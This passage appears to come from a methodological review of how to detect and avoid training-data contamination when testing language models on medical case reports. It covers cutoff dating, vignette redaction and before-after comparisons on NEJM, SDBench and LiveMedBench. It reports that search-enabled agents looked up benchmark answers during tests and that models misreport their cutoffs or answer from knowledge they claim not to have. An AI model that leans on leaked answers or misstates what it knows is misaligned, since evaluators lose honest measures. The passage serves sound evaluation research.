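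The audit team also searched for copied images, much as Google had searched for copied text. They used software to find the closest match for each benchmark image among 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central. The software flagged 19.8% of SLAKE images with one image-recognition model and 4.2% with a stricter one. When the researchers looked at all 20 flagged images, they found at most one possible duplicate. The rest showed the same part of the body from the same angle in different patients. The audited models also did not do consistently better on questions about the flagged images.

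Xu and colleagues warn that a positive result is only circumstantial evidence that a model trained on the test. Their earlier drafts treated several of the signals as contamination, but they withdrew those claims after testing BLIP-2.

### Why a negative result does not clear a model

A negative result is weaker evidence still, because the methods may miss most of what a model has seen. Let *s* be the share of test cases that were in the training data, as before, and let *d* be the share of those cases that a probe detects. If the probe never flags an unseen case, the probability that the model has seen a case despite a negative result is

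*s*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *s*·*d*)

Suppose the probability *s* that the model has seen a case is 0.5, and the probe's detection rate *d* is 0.02, which is close to the rate for hospital records with short prompts. A negative result then lowers the probability that the model has seen the case from 50% to 49.5%. For a negative result to lower it to 5%, the probe would have to detect about 95% of the cases the model has seen.

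A model that cannot continue a case may still be able to use it to answer correctly. Li and colleagues tested a medical version of Llama 3 that had certainly trained on the MedMCQA questions. It restored missing answer options more often than Llama 3 itself, but it almost never reproduced a long passage, so a completion probe would have found almost nothing.

*Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* used 1,933 radiology case reports from the Eurorad collection. The researchers also could not rule out contamination, and noted that the field still lacked robust, validated ways to detect it. They instead checked their results on a private set of brain scans. The models ranked in largely the same order, though some did worse than on the published cases.

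Publication dates can rule out contamination without probing the model for what it has retained. If a case first became public after the last training data was collected, the data cannot contain the report, a paraphrase of it or a table that lists its diagnosis. An outsider can look up the publication date without access to the model, but must trust the developer's stated cutoff, which is especially risky for cases published soon after it.

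## How a set of post-cutoff cases is built

To build a post-cutoff set, researchers first establish when each model's training data ends. They choose a source of case reports, find out when each report first became public and discard those that are too old. They then remove the diagnosis from the remaining reports and check the vignettes for clues to it. Finally, they finalize the system's design before running it on the cases and prevent it from looking up the answers.

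Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this for skin diseases. They were testing an assistant that searches a medical library before it answers, and they ran it with five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The models might have trained on public exam questions, so the team also wrote new questions from case reports that first became public on or after 1 January 2025:

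| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open-access reports with a recorded year of 2025 or later | 1,372 |
| Reports that failed the date check | 96 (7.0%) |
| Draft questions | 1,538 |
| Drafts that failed the quality check | 477 |
| Further questions dropped because their report failed the date check | 63 |
| Final questions | 998, from 893 reports |

The 63 late removals suggest that the team drafted some questions before it had finished checking dates. The team's main comparison used only the 437 of 998 questions for which the assistant rated the material it found in its library as sufficient.

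### Establishing each model's cutoff

A team that tests several models on the same cases needs cases published after the latest of the models' cutoffs. GPT-5's cutoff is September 2024, according to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), so the dermatology set left a margin of three months for that model. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) followed the same rule in *BioStudyBench*, where they asked eight newer models to reproduce the findings of biomedical studies. The models' reported cutoffs ranged from September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so they used only studies first published in July 2026 or later.

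Using the same date for every model makes scores easy to compare, but it excludes cases that some of the models could be tested on. The Google team's collection has 39 NEJM Case Records for 2022. At that yearly rate, about 29 cases would be post-cutoff for Qwen3.8 but too old for a set that also had to suit Claude Opus 5.5. The alternative is to apply the date rule separately to each pair of model and question, as *WorldReasoner* (2026) does for forecasting questions. This gives each model as many cases as possible, but the models are no longer tested on the same cases.

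Developers often give only the month of a model's training cutoff. Lopez and colleagues counted an NEJM case as pre-cutoff if it was published by the end of the stated month, and they excluded models with unknown cutoffs from that analysis.

A stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that examples of users' preferences collected later can reveal a little about events after that cutoff. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since a visit that month was already under discussion in October. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used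 only models whose cutoffs came before its test questions, but acknowledges that this does not rule out newer data in their later training.

The cutoff can also change while the model's name stays the same. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Supporting Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, Sousa, Rocha and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on a Portuguese medical exam from November 2024 and graded each model's contamination risk by its cutoff. They put the "latest" GPT-4o in the medium-risk group, for models with cutoffs shortly after the exam. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a cutoff about a year earlier. If a study reports only "GPT-4o", readers can't tell which cases were post-cutoff. Reporting the exact version identifier, which usually contains a date, solves this problem.

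### Reported and effective cutoffs

A model may have learned little about the last months or years before its reported cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a resource as the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge of it. To find this date for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions, from 2016 to 2023, of about 5,000 heavily edited articles and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version.

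Three models trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2020 were best at predicting article versions from that month. The RedPajama model was best at predicting versions from 2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found two causes for such mismatches. New collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, and the software that removes duplicates misses near-copies, so several old versions of the same article can remain in the data.

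Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimated cutoffs from models' answers instead. They wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which a model's accuracy suddenly dropped:

| Model | Cutoff reported by the developer | Drops in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
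| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 before its first drop, 0.93 between the first and second drops, and 0.05 after the second. The team suggests that the model's first round of pretraining may have ended in early 2023, with more selective additions after that.

The estimated cutoff depends on the subject of the questions. Llama 3.3 has a reported cutoff of December 2023, and the estimate from the news questions was October 2023. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on facts for financial research, and the same model's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. Neither test used case reports, so neither can give an effective cutoff for them.

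It is safer to select post-cutoff cases by the model's reported training cutoff than by an earlier effective cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B has little knowledge of news from after September 2023, but its training data may still include some case reports from 2024. Effective cutoffs matter more for the older cases in a before-after comparison, because pre-cutoff cases that were not in the training data make the gap between the two sets smaller.

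Models can misreport their own training cutoffs, so asking a model cannot replace either date. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Models also misjudge which individual facts they know. GPT-5 said it did not know some financial facts from within its measured period of knowledge, yet it answered 75% of them correctly, compared with 33% of later facts. An evaluator therefore cannot make an old set safe by removing the cases that a model says it recognises.

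Telling the model to ignore information from after a certain date does not work either. When researchers told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of facts it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports a similar problem in forecasting, where a model's answers can leave out later events and still be more accurate because those events were in its training data.

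### Using the release date

When the cutoff is unknown, the cautious rule is to use only cases published after the model's release. This is reliable for models that anyone can download, because the downloaded copy does not change. Pęzik and colleagues point out that it is less reliable for models that run only on the developer's servers, where they can be changed after release. Most developers do, however, give a new version a new identifier.

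The release-date rule can exclude many cases. OpenAI's o3-mini has a reported cutoff of October 2023 and came out in January 2025, so the rule would exclude about 49 NEJM Case Records from the 15 months in between. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the reported cutoff as a compromise. A three-month buffer would exclude about ten cases, but this option requires a reported cutoff. They also note that the time between cutoff and release is getting shorter, which reduces the number of cases the release-date rule excludes.

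MedR-Bench used a less cautious rule. Only two of its five models had disclosed cutoffs, and the later one was June 2024, so it excluded reports published before July 2024. It argued that this date was probably adequate for the other three models because they were released around the same time as the first two and performed similarly. Similar performance is a weak reason, because a worse model that had seen some of the cases could reach a similar score.

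Some outside evidence supports the date. Based on the news questions, the estimated cutoff of a later version of DeepSeek-R1, one of the three models, is mid-July 2024. But the release-date rule would have excluded another seven months of reports, because two of the three models came out in January 2025. The MedR-Bench team acknowledges that it cannot guarantee that the cases were absent from every model's training data.

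### Choosing a source and dating each case

The source determines how many cases remain after these checks. PubMed Central's open-access collection contained 1,372 candidate reports on skin diseases alone, while the NEJM series would take about 35 years to publish that many cases. But the NEJM cases have a more uniform format, and a pathologist has usually confirmed the diagnosis. Some benchmarks combine sources. *MedReaMM* (2026), for example, takes cases from NEJM, *The Lancet* and the radiology collection Eurorad.

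The year in a database record is not enough to date a report. It is usually the year of the printed issue, but many journals put articles online months earlier, and authors may post a public draft (a preprint) before that. A report dated 2025 could therefore have been online in mid-2024, when developers were still collecting training data.

Chanda and colleagues looked up each report in PubMed and in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. They used the earliest date on which the report appeared as a preprint, online, in PubMed or in print. They ignored submission, revision and acceptance dates because the text was not yet public. They looked for preprints by following publishers' links and searching Crossref for almost identical titles, so they could have missed a preprint with a very different title and no link.

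Removing questions based on reports that were public too early probably made only a small difference to the scores. Of the 1,061 questions that had passed the quality check, 63 (5.9%) came from such reports. If a model had seen the reports behind all 63, could answer 60% of the questions without recall, and could use recall to answer 40% of the rest, leaving the 63 in would raise its score by about 1 percentage point. The effect could be larger in specialties where preprints are more common. Li, Karim and Gensbigler dropped 95 candidate studies because of earlier preprints.

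They also found that some databases record 1 January when the month and day are missing. This makes a report look older than it is, so a team selecting cases may discard a usable one. The error does more harm in a search tool meant to hide recent articles, because a paper from September 2026 that is recorded as 1 January 2026 would pass a filter set to June 2026.

### Cases that were public in another form

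A patient's diagnosis may become public before the article is published. Doctors often present unusual patients at conferences, and the published abstract may name the disease. A CPC is a talk before it becomes an article. One patient may also appear in two articles, for instance when surgeons report an operation and geneticists later report the mutation behind the disease. The second article would pass a date check even if the first was in the training data.

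PubMed and Crossref list publications, not patients, so their dates don't show whether the same patient was described earlier. To check, an evaluator can search for the diagnosis together with the patient's age, sex and hospital, and read any earlier work by the same authors that the case report cites. This search takes time and will miss talks that left no searchable record. It is most worthwhile for very rare diseases, where an earlier report on the same patient is easier to find.

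The same problem affects systems that search a library. The dermatology assistant could search 7,936 case reports from 2004 to 2024. This library could not include any of the test reports, but it could include an earlier report on one of the same patients. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) recommends, in a reporting checklist, that researchers keep the publication identifier of every test case and report whether the test sources overlap with the material the system can search. Whether the same patient appears twice is a separate question on the checklist.

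### Removing the diagnosis

Many case reports refer to the disease throughout, so cutting the text at a heading, as with NEJM cases, is not enough to hide the diagnosis. Even NEJM text may need further editing. *InclusionMed* (2026) adapted 312 Case Records into a standard format without the final diagnosis, the pathology findings or the expert's discussion, then removed any other wording that disclosed the diagnosis.

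Larger projects use a language model for this work. Chanda and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite each report as a vignette without the diagnosis, then to check each question against the original report. A question passed if it had one defensible answer, did not reveal that answer, agreed with the report and could be answered without a picture. The check removed 477 of the 1,538 drafts, including 457 (almost 30% of all drafts) that gave away the answer. Selecting cases by date would not have caught these leaks, because they had nothing to do with training data.

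Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the models' answers. If it missed a clue while writing a vignette, it could miss it again during the check, so a human review of a sample would help. For *MedReaMM*, three medical students compared the cases with the original articles. They looked for the diagnosis in the text and captions, for captions that interpreted an image instead of describing it, and for images taken after the diagnosis, such as one showing the patient recovering.

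Missing information can also hint at the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced SDBench, in which a model has to request each finding and a second language model answers from the full case file. At first, the second model replied "Not Available" when the article did not mention a test, but this signalled that the real doctors had been pursuing something else. The team changed the second model to invent plausible results instead. Physicians then reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but concluded that none revealed the diagnosis. MedR-Bench's simulated patient still says when a requested test is not in the report.

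Rewriting can also introduce errors. MedR-Bench used GPT-4o to select suitable cases from 3,817 reports and convert them into a structured format, and it acknowledges that the conversion may have added mistakes. A model could drop a laboratory result or change the order of symptoms, which might make a case impossible to solve. A model given the diagnosis could also make a case easier by keeping the findings that support it and leaving out the distracting ones. *LiveClin* (2026) turns reports into multi-step exam questions and puts the questions through several layers of quality checks.

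Conversion errors are a bigger problem in a before-after comparison if researchers prepared the older and newer cases differently. If physicians edited the old vignettes and a language model wrote the new ones, a drop in accuracy on the new ones could come from the writing. Preparing both sets the same way avoids most of this problem.

### Freezing the system and blocking answer lookup

Developers can tune a system to the test cases without training on them, for example by trying many prompts and keeping the one that scores best. They therefore need to settle the prompt, model version and grading rules before the first run. The SDBench team did this by hiding its 56 newest cases until its methods were final.

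Using only cases published after the training cutoff does not prevent contamination if the model can search the web, because it can look up the answer during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, a public set based on US licensing exams. For 60 of them, it visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. Its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so the lookups had little room to raise the score. They could raise it far more on cases that a model cannot solve unaided.

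Another tool, Valyu, found none of the MedQA answers, perhaps because it seems to search curated sources such as PubMed instead of the open web. But it found the answers to 78% of the questions in PubMedQA, which come from PubMed articles. Case reports are more like PubMedQA, because a tool that searches the medical literature is likely to find the original article. Wang and colleagues also found leaks for recently released benchmarks, so search tools can find answers to new questions too.

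The simplest solution is to turn search off. If the system needs search, researchers can restrict the results by date, but ordinary search engines do this badly. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January through September 2024 and still got a page about the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Web pages can change without getting a new date, and sidebars may show recent news.

Li, Karim and Gensbigler went further by disabling web search, limiting their agents to selected literature and data services, and checking the date of every record a second time. They also blocked the identifiers and web addresses of the article behind each task and removed links to later papers that cited it. None of the 8,071 records the agents received had a date after the cutoff. The team still warns that an accessible source might contain the answer, since a record's date does not show everything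 in it.

Physicians in a comparison group can look up answers too. SDBench's 21 physicians were not allowed to use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the NEJM cases are on the internet. The ban also took away tools that doctors use at work, so their average accuracy of 20% may understate how well they would do in practice. Such bans are hard to enforce remotely. In a separate part of the dermatology study, 46 physicians answered exam questions online under a similar rule, and the researchers could not verify that they had followed it.

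## What comparisons of older and newer cases have found

Researchers check for memorisation by testing a model on cases from before and after its training cutoff, then subtracting its accuracy on the newer cases from its accuracy on the older ones. A model that has memorised published cases should do better on the older ones, which would make this before-after gap positive. Comparisons that use case reports have mostly found small or negative gaps. The main contrary result comes from *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which uses medical questions posted online. In that study, 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the whole collection.

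### Early tests of ChatGPT

Hirosawa, Kawamura and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes*, tested two versions of ChatGPT on 52 case reports published between 2016 and 2022. The reports came from the general internal medicine department of a Japanese university hospital, where other doctors often send patients who are difficult to diagnose. The team gave a vignette of each case to the GPT-3.5 version in March 2023 and to the GPT-4 version in April, and asked for ten suspected illnesses. Two physicians counted a list as correct if it included the diagnosis or something close enough to lead to prompt and appropriate treatment. GPT-4's lists were correct in 43 cases (83%) and GPT-3.5's in 38 (73%).

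The team understood that the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended in early 2021, so it compared the 24 reports from before 2021 with the 16 from 2022 and left out the 12 from 2021. (The abstract says "before 2011", which is a misprint.) The team expected higher scores on the older reports, since the models might have seen them. GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 17 of the 24 older reports (71%) and 9 of the 16 newer ones (56%). But its full lists included the correct diagnosis about equally often, for 83% of the older reports and 81% of the newer ones. GPT-3.5 did better on the newer reports, with the correct diagnosis in its lists for 81% of them and 71% of the older ones. None of these differences was statistically significant.

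By subtraction, GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first in five of the 12 reports from 2021 (42%) and GPT-3.5 in three (25%). Both models did worse on these reports than on the older or the newer ones. If recall had determined the scores, those for 2021, the year of the cutoff, should have fallen between the scores for the older and newer reports.

Hirosawa and colleagues also compared 39 open-access reports with 13 subscription-only ones, because they expected the models to have trained mainly on freely available text. Again, the results were slightly contrary to the prediction. GPT-4's lists included the right diagnosis for 82% of the open-access reports and 85% of the subscription-only ones. GPT-3.5 ranked the right diagnosis first for 36% of the open-access reports and 62% of the subscription-only ones, though this difference was not significant either.

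However, a report's title is visible without a subscription. One report in the set, about a patient with decompression sickness, is called "Hepatic portal venous gas after diving", which hints at the diagnosis. But the vignette alone also seems to have been enough, since GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a physician who did not know the case all listed decompression sickness and gas embolism as their top two diagnoses, in one order or the other.

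In *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy*, Shieh, Tran and colleagues (2024) took 109 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and searched PubMed for a case report on the disease in each one. This gave them 63 reports. They removed test results that would have settled the diagnosis and asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, for the three most likely diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the three in 47 cases (75%) and came first in 33 (52%).

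Shieh and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 63 case reports, 54 from before 2021 and nine from after 2021. They found no statistical difference between the two groups and gave the separate scores only in a supplementary table. With nine newer reports, a single answer changes that group's score by 11 percentage points, so the comparison could hardly have detected a difference. Because so many of the reports were old, they raised the possibility that ChatGPT was reproducing material from its training data.

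The same study contains another comparison of older and newer material, although the team did not present it as one. The practice questions came from a sample exam released in June 2022, which the team considered too recent to be in the training data. On the 63 questions with a matching case report, GPT-4 answered 86% correctly, compared with 75% for the mostly older reports. Exam questions are easier because they use standard presentations and list possible answers, and here the format clearly mattered more than any help from recall.

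### Llama 3.1 and o1-preview on NEJM cases

The NEJM cases allow a cleaner comparison because their format is uniform. In August 2024, Buckley and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the 70 cases from 2021 and 2022 that Kanjee and colleagues had used with GPT-4. They added 22 cases published between January and July 2024, after the model's pretraining ended in December 2023. They did not let the model search the internet, and two physicians graded every list of diagnoses.

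Llama 3.1 listed the diagnosis in 49 of the 70 older cases (70%) and 16 of the 22 newer ones (73%). It ranked the diagnosis first in 29 of the older cases (41%) and 10 of the newer ones (45%). Buckley and colleagues took the similar scores as some reassurance that the model was not relying on memory. They acknowledged that the study had limited power to detect differences between models, and the comparison by date, with only 22 newer cases, is even smaller.

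Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview all 143 diagnostic cases that NEJM published from 2021 to September 2024 and split the results at October 2023, when the model's pretraining ended. According to their preprint, the model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones. These percentages and the overall figure of 78.3% fit 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones.

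This gap of 6.3 points is in the direction that recall would produce. The p-value was 0.59, so if the date made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur more than half the time. Brodeur and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of a significant difference, which is fair but does not show that the two scores were the same.

The gap matters most for the comparison with GPT-4. On the 70 cases from 2021 and 2022, which all predate o1-preview's cutoff but mostly postdate GPT-4's, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or something very close in 88.6%, against 72.9% for GPT-4. If recall accounted for the whole 6.3-point gap and helped equally on this more lenient measure, o1-preview would still lead by about 9 points. The gap is so uncertain that recall could have contributed more or less than 6.3 points.

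Brodeur and colleagues illustrate o1-preview's advantage with three cases that GPT-4 had missed. Their case numbers show that all three appeared after GPT-4's training cutoff of September 2021 and before o1-preview's of October 2023, so only o1-preview could easily have trained on them. Yet its success on Case 36-2021 does not look like recall. The patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, which people usually catch from animals or fish. The model ranked this infection third, behind anthrax and tularemia, though a model that remembered the case should have had no reason to prefer anthrax.

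The team also asked o1-preview which tests it would order next, and two physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5% of the cases they could score. The comparison by publication date does not include these answers. One failure was Case 30-2023, published shortly before pretraining ended. The decisive test was a blood ammonia level, which was not among the 20 investigations o1-preview proposed.

### SDBench and its 56 hidden cases

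All of the tests so far gave the model the whole vignette at once. In SDBench, the model instead has to request each finding. Nori and colleagues built the benchmark at Microsoft from 304 consecutive NEJM cases published between 2017 and 2025.

Each encounter starts with a summary of two or three sentences, which may give the patient's age, main complaint and response to initial treatment. The model can then ask questions or order specific tests, but it gets no answer to a vague request. When it is ready, it commits to a single diagnosis, which another language model grades on a five-point scale. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The costs come from a US health system's price list, plus $300 for each physician visit.

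Nori and colleagues tested ordinary models and their own system, MAI-DxO, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps the list of possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model and no budget limit, the panel solved 81.9% of the 304 cases at an average cost of $4,735, compared with 78.6% at $7,850 for o3 on its own.

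One encounter shows how difficult it is to recognise recall from a transcript. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, then confirmed the poisoning for a total of $795. The team credits the panel's practice of considering what a patient could have been exposed to in hospital. A system that remembered the case would also be expected to ask such a specific question, but the team's explanation seems better because o3 alone, with the same training data, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong.

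The 56 cases that the team kept hidden during development were the newest, from 2024 and 2025, so they also allowed a check for memorisation. The systems tended to do better on them than on the full set. MAI-DxO with o3 diagnosed 47 of the 56 correctly (83.9%), according to an appendix. If that figure comes from the same configuration as the 81.9% for the full set, accuracy on the 248 older cases was 81.5%, and the before-after gap is about −2 points.

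The costs, by contrast, give slight evidence of recall, which should make the older cases cheaper to solve. MAI-DxO spent an average of $5,084 on the hidden cases and, on the same assumption about the configuration, about $4,660 on the older ones, or 8% less. However, the newer patients may have needed more expensive tests, and Nori and colleagues did not compare the costs by date.

The paper says that "the majority" of the hidden cases came after the training cutoffs of the models tested, but a figure caption calls the cases "provably outside the training corpora". The caption is too strong, because the remaining cases could have been in the training data and the models could have memorised them.

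The claim that most of the hidden cases were published after the training cutoff does not hold for every model. Case numbering restarts each year, and the newest case in the series when the team ran its system in late June 2025 was Case 18-2025, so at most 18 of the 56 hidden cases can date from 2025. Yan and colleagues list a cutoff of January 2025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, so at least two thirds of the hidden cases were published before its cutoff. The claim does hold for GPT-4.1, the model the team mainly used to develop MAI-DxO. Its listed cutoff is June 2024, and roughly two thirds of the hidden cases were published after that.

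### Lopez and colleagues' test of 21 configurations

Lopez and colleagues used more recent cases and many more models. They started with 78 NEJM cases published from January 2024 to January 2026. A clinician excluded 17, mostly because nobody could have reached the diagnosis from the opening section alone. The team tested eight models on the remaining 61 cases, using 21 configurations that differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. GPT-5, for example, had five settings. They ran each configuration on every case 20 times under each of three conditions: the vignette alone, the vignette with an expert's notes, and the vignette with misleading notes.

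The repeated runs were necessary because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the right diagnosis appears in 15 of 20 lists, the model's rate for that case is 75%. For the comparison by date, Lopez and colleagues reduced each case's 20 runs to this rate. This was the right choice because running a case 20 times gives more information about that case but does not add new patients.

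They then used a permutation test. For each configuration, they calculated the average difference between the older and newer cases, shuffled the labels "older" and "newer" among the cases many times, and counted how often a shuffle produced a difference at least as large. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only better results on older cases. With about 20 configurations, one would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they applied a standard correction for multiple tests. After the correction, they found no consistent advantage for pre-cutoff cases across models or conditions.

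This is the broadest negative result on NEJM cases, but it amounts to fewer than 21 independent tests. The test needs cases from before and after a model's cutoff. GPT-4o's reported cutoff is October 2023 and Llama 3.3's is December 2023, so all 61 cases were post-cutoff for both models, and neither could be included. That leaves at most 19 configurations of six models. The five versions of GPT-5 have the same cutoff and were tested on the same cases, and they probably get many of the same ones right and wrong.

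The split between older and newer cases also differs by model. If the 61 cases are spread evenly over the 25 months, about 22 predate GPT-5's cutoff of September 2024, and about 32 predate Gemini 3 Pro's listed cutoff of January 2025.

Misleading notes lowered the models' scores by 5.4 points on average, but they lowered the scores of the two models that dropped out, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, by 29.8 and 17.2 points. Neither model should have seen any of the cases, so these larger drops fit the idea that recall makes a model harder to mislead. However, both models are also older and do not reason at length before answering, and GPT-5 and Qwen3 were easier to mislead with their reasoning turned off. The comparison by date included the runs with misleading notes and found no consistent advantage for older cases there either, which makes recall the less likely explanation.

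### LiveMedBench

Yan and colleagues took their cases from four online medical communities instead of journals, two in English (iCliniq and the Student Doctor Network) and two in Chinese (DXY and Medlive). Some posts come from patients seeking advice, others from doctors or students discussing a patient. The team kept threads from January 2023 onwards that had at least one reply from a verified physician. Language models then turned each thread into a description of the patient, a question and the physician's advice. They discarded threads whose advice contradicted published medical evidence, which left 2,756 cases.

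The scores do not measure diagnosis alone. For each case, a language model converts the physician's advice into a list of criteria, about six on average, and gives each a weight between −10 and 10. Positive weights reward correct content and negative weights penalise harmful or false statements. GPT-4.1 then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

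with anything below 0 counted as 0. Suppose the criteria for a patient with a stomach infection are naming norovirus as the likely cause (10), advising fluids (5) and recommending antibiotics (−10). An answer that names norovirus and advises fluids scores 15/15, or 100%. If it also recommends antibiotics, it scores 5/15, or 33%.

The best model, GPT-5.2, scored only 39.2%, and many well-known models scored below 20%. Two physicians checked the grading on 50 cases, and their scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the automatic ones, so individual scores are fairly rough, though averages over thousands of cases are steadier. The same software prepared the old and new cases, which removes one possible cause of a false gap between their scores.

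The team compared each model's score on the full set with its score on cases from after the model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer had not disclosed a cutoff. The post-cutoff score was lower for 32 of the 38 models. The largest drop was 3.99% (apparently percentage points), for Kimi K2. Yan and colleagues attribute the drops to contamination and outdated medical knowledge, and in the abstract they describe the drops as confirming pervasive contamination risks.

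The comparison has an odd feature that makes the drops look smaller than the before-after gaps. The full set includes the post-cutoff cases, so the newer cases are partly being compared with themselves. If *w* is the share of cases that are post-cutoff for a model, then

before-after gap = drop / (1 − *w*)

Kimi K2's listed date is July 2025. If the cases are spread evenly from January 2023 to January 2026, about 16% are post-cutoff, and a drop of 3.99 points corresponds to a gap of about 4.8 points between pre-cutoff and post-cutoff cases. The adjustment is much larger for a model with an early cutoff. About 73% of the cases would be post-cutoff for GPT-4o, so a 1-point drop would mean a gap of 3.7 points. The drops are therefore not comparable between models.

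The decline in 32 of 38 models is weaker evidence than it would be if each model were an independent test. In that case, with an even chance of going up or down, 32 or more would decline only about once in 80,000 tries. But all the models answered questions from the same collection, and their post-cutoff cases overlap heavily, since 23 of the 38 models have listed dates in 2025. If the cases from late 2025 were harder, or their criteria stricter, most of the models would score lower on them. Several models also come from the same family. For example, all the versions of GLM declined.

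Yan and colleagues also tested six models separately on cases from January 2026. All six scored lower than on the full set, by 1.1 to 6.8 points. GPT-5.2 fell from 39.2% to 36.8%, and the small model Qwen3-14B fell from 15.5% to 8.7%. All six recovered some of the loss when they could look up medical literature, which is consistent with outdated knowledge being part of the cause.

The result is still worth taking seriously because anyone can read these forum threads without a subscription, and developers collect much of their training data from public web pages. An iCliniq thread is therefore more likely to be in a model's training data than the full text of an NEJM case. The scoring may also reward recall more directly, because the criteria come from one physician's reply. A model that has memorized the reply could repeat details that another competent doctor would have left out.

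### The results side by side

The table gives the before-after gap in percentage points wherever a study's figures allow it. The percentages for SDBench are based on the assumption that both published figures describe the same configuration.

| Study | Model and measure | Older cases | Newer cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirosawa and colleagues | GPT-4, in top ten | 20 of 24 (83%) | 13 of 16 (81%) | +2 |
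| | GPT-4, ranked first | 17 of 24 (71%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | +15 |
| | GPT-3.5, in top ten | 17 of 24 (71%) | 13 of 16 (81%) | −10 |
| | GPT-3.5, ranked first | 11 of 24 (46%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | −4 |
| Shieh and colleagues | GPT-4, in top three | 54 cases | 9 cases | Not significant |
| Buckley and colleagues | Llama 3.1, on the list | 49 of 70 (70%) | 16 of 22 (73%) | −3 |
| | Llama 3.1, ranked first | 29 of 70 (41%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | −4 |
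| Brodeur and colleagues | o1-preview, on the list | 79.8% of about 109 | 73.5% of about 34 | +6 |
| Nori and colleagues | MAI-DxO with o3, single diagnosis | 81.5% of 248 | 83.9% of 56 | −2 |
| Lopez and colleagues | Up to 19 configurations, on the list | 61 cases in total, split by each model's cutoff | | No consistent advantage for older cases |
| Yan and colleagues | 38 models, score for advice | 2,756 cases in total, split by each model's cutoff | | Newer cases below the full set for 32 models, by up to 3.99 |

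Five of the eight numerical gaps are negative, and Google's comparison of older and newer NEJM cases was similarly mixed. If recall added a great deal to these scores, the gaps should be mostly positive. A gain of a few points from recall could easily be hidden in results this scattered.

LiveMedBench does not necessarily contradict the studies of NEJM cases, because recall adds more to a low score than to a high one. The formula for recall applies only loosely to LiveMedBench, which awards partial credit. But if recall lets a model solve 5% of the cases it would otherwise miss, a model that scores 20% on unseen cases gains 4 points on cases it has seen, while a model that solves 75% of NEJM cases without recall gains just over 1 point. The same amount of recall could therefore produce a visible drop on LiveMedBench and go unnoticed on the NEJM cases.

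In two of the NEJM comparisons, "newer" also means only that a case was published after pretraining ended. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the cases that Brodeur and colleagues used end that month. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the month of the last case in Buckley and colleagues' set. Almost none of the cases in either set were published after the model's release. Any newer cases that entered the models' later training stages would have raised the scores on the newer group and narrowed the gap.

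## How many recent cases a test needs

A later starting date makes it less likely that a model has seen the test cases but leaves fewer cases to test. The comparisons on NEJM cases had 20 to 65 newer cases per model. In groups that small, chance alone can easily move a score by 10 points, so a moderate amount of recall of memorized cases could go unnoticed.

### The supply of NEJM cases

NEJM publishes about three Case Records a month, judging by Lopez and colleagues, who found 78 in 25 months and could use 61. The rate has been fairly steady. McDuff and colleagues' collection has 34 to 39 cases for each year from 2014 to 2017 and for 2021 and 2022, excluding a few that were mainly about treatment.

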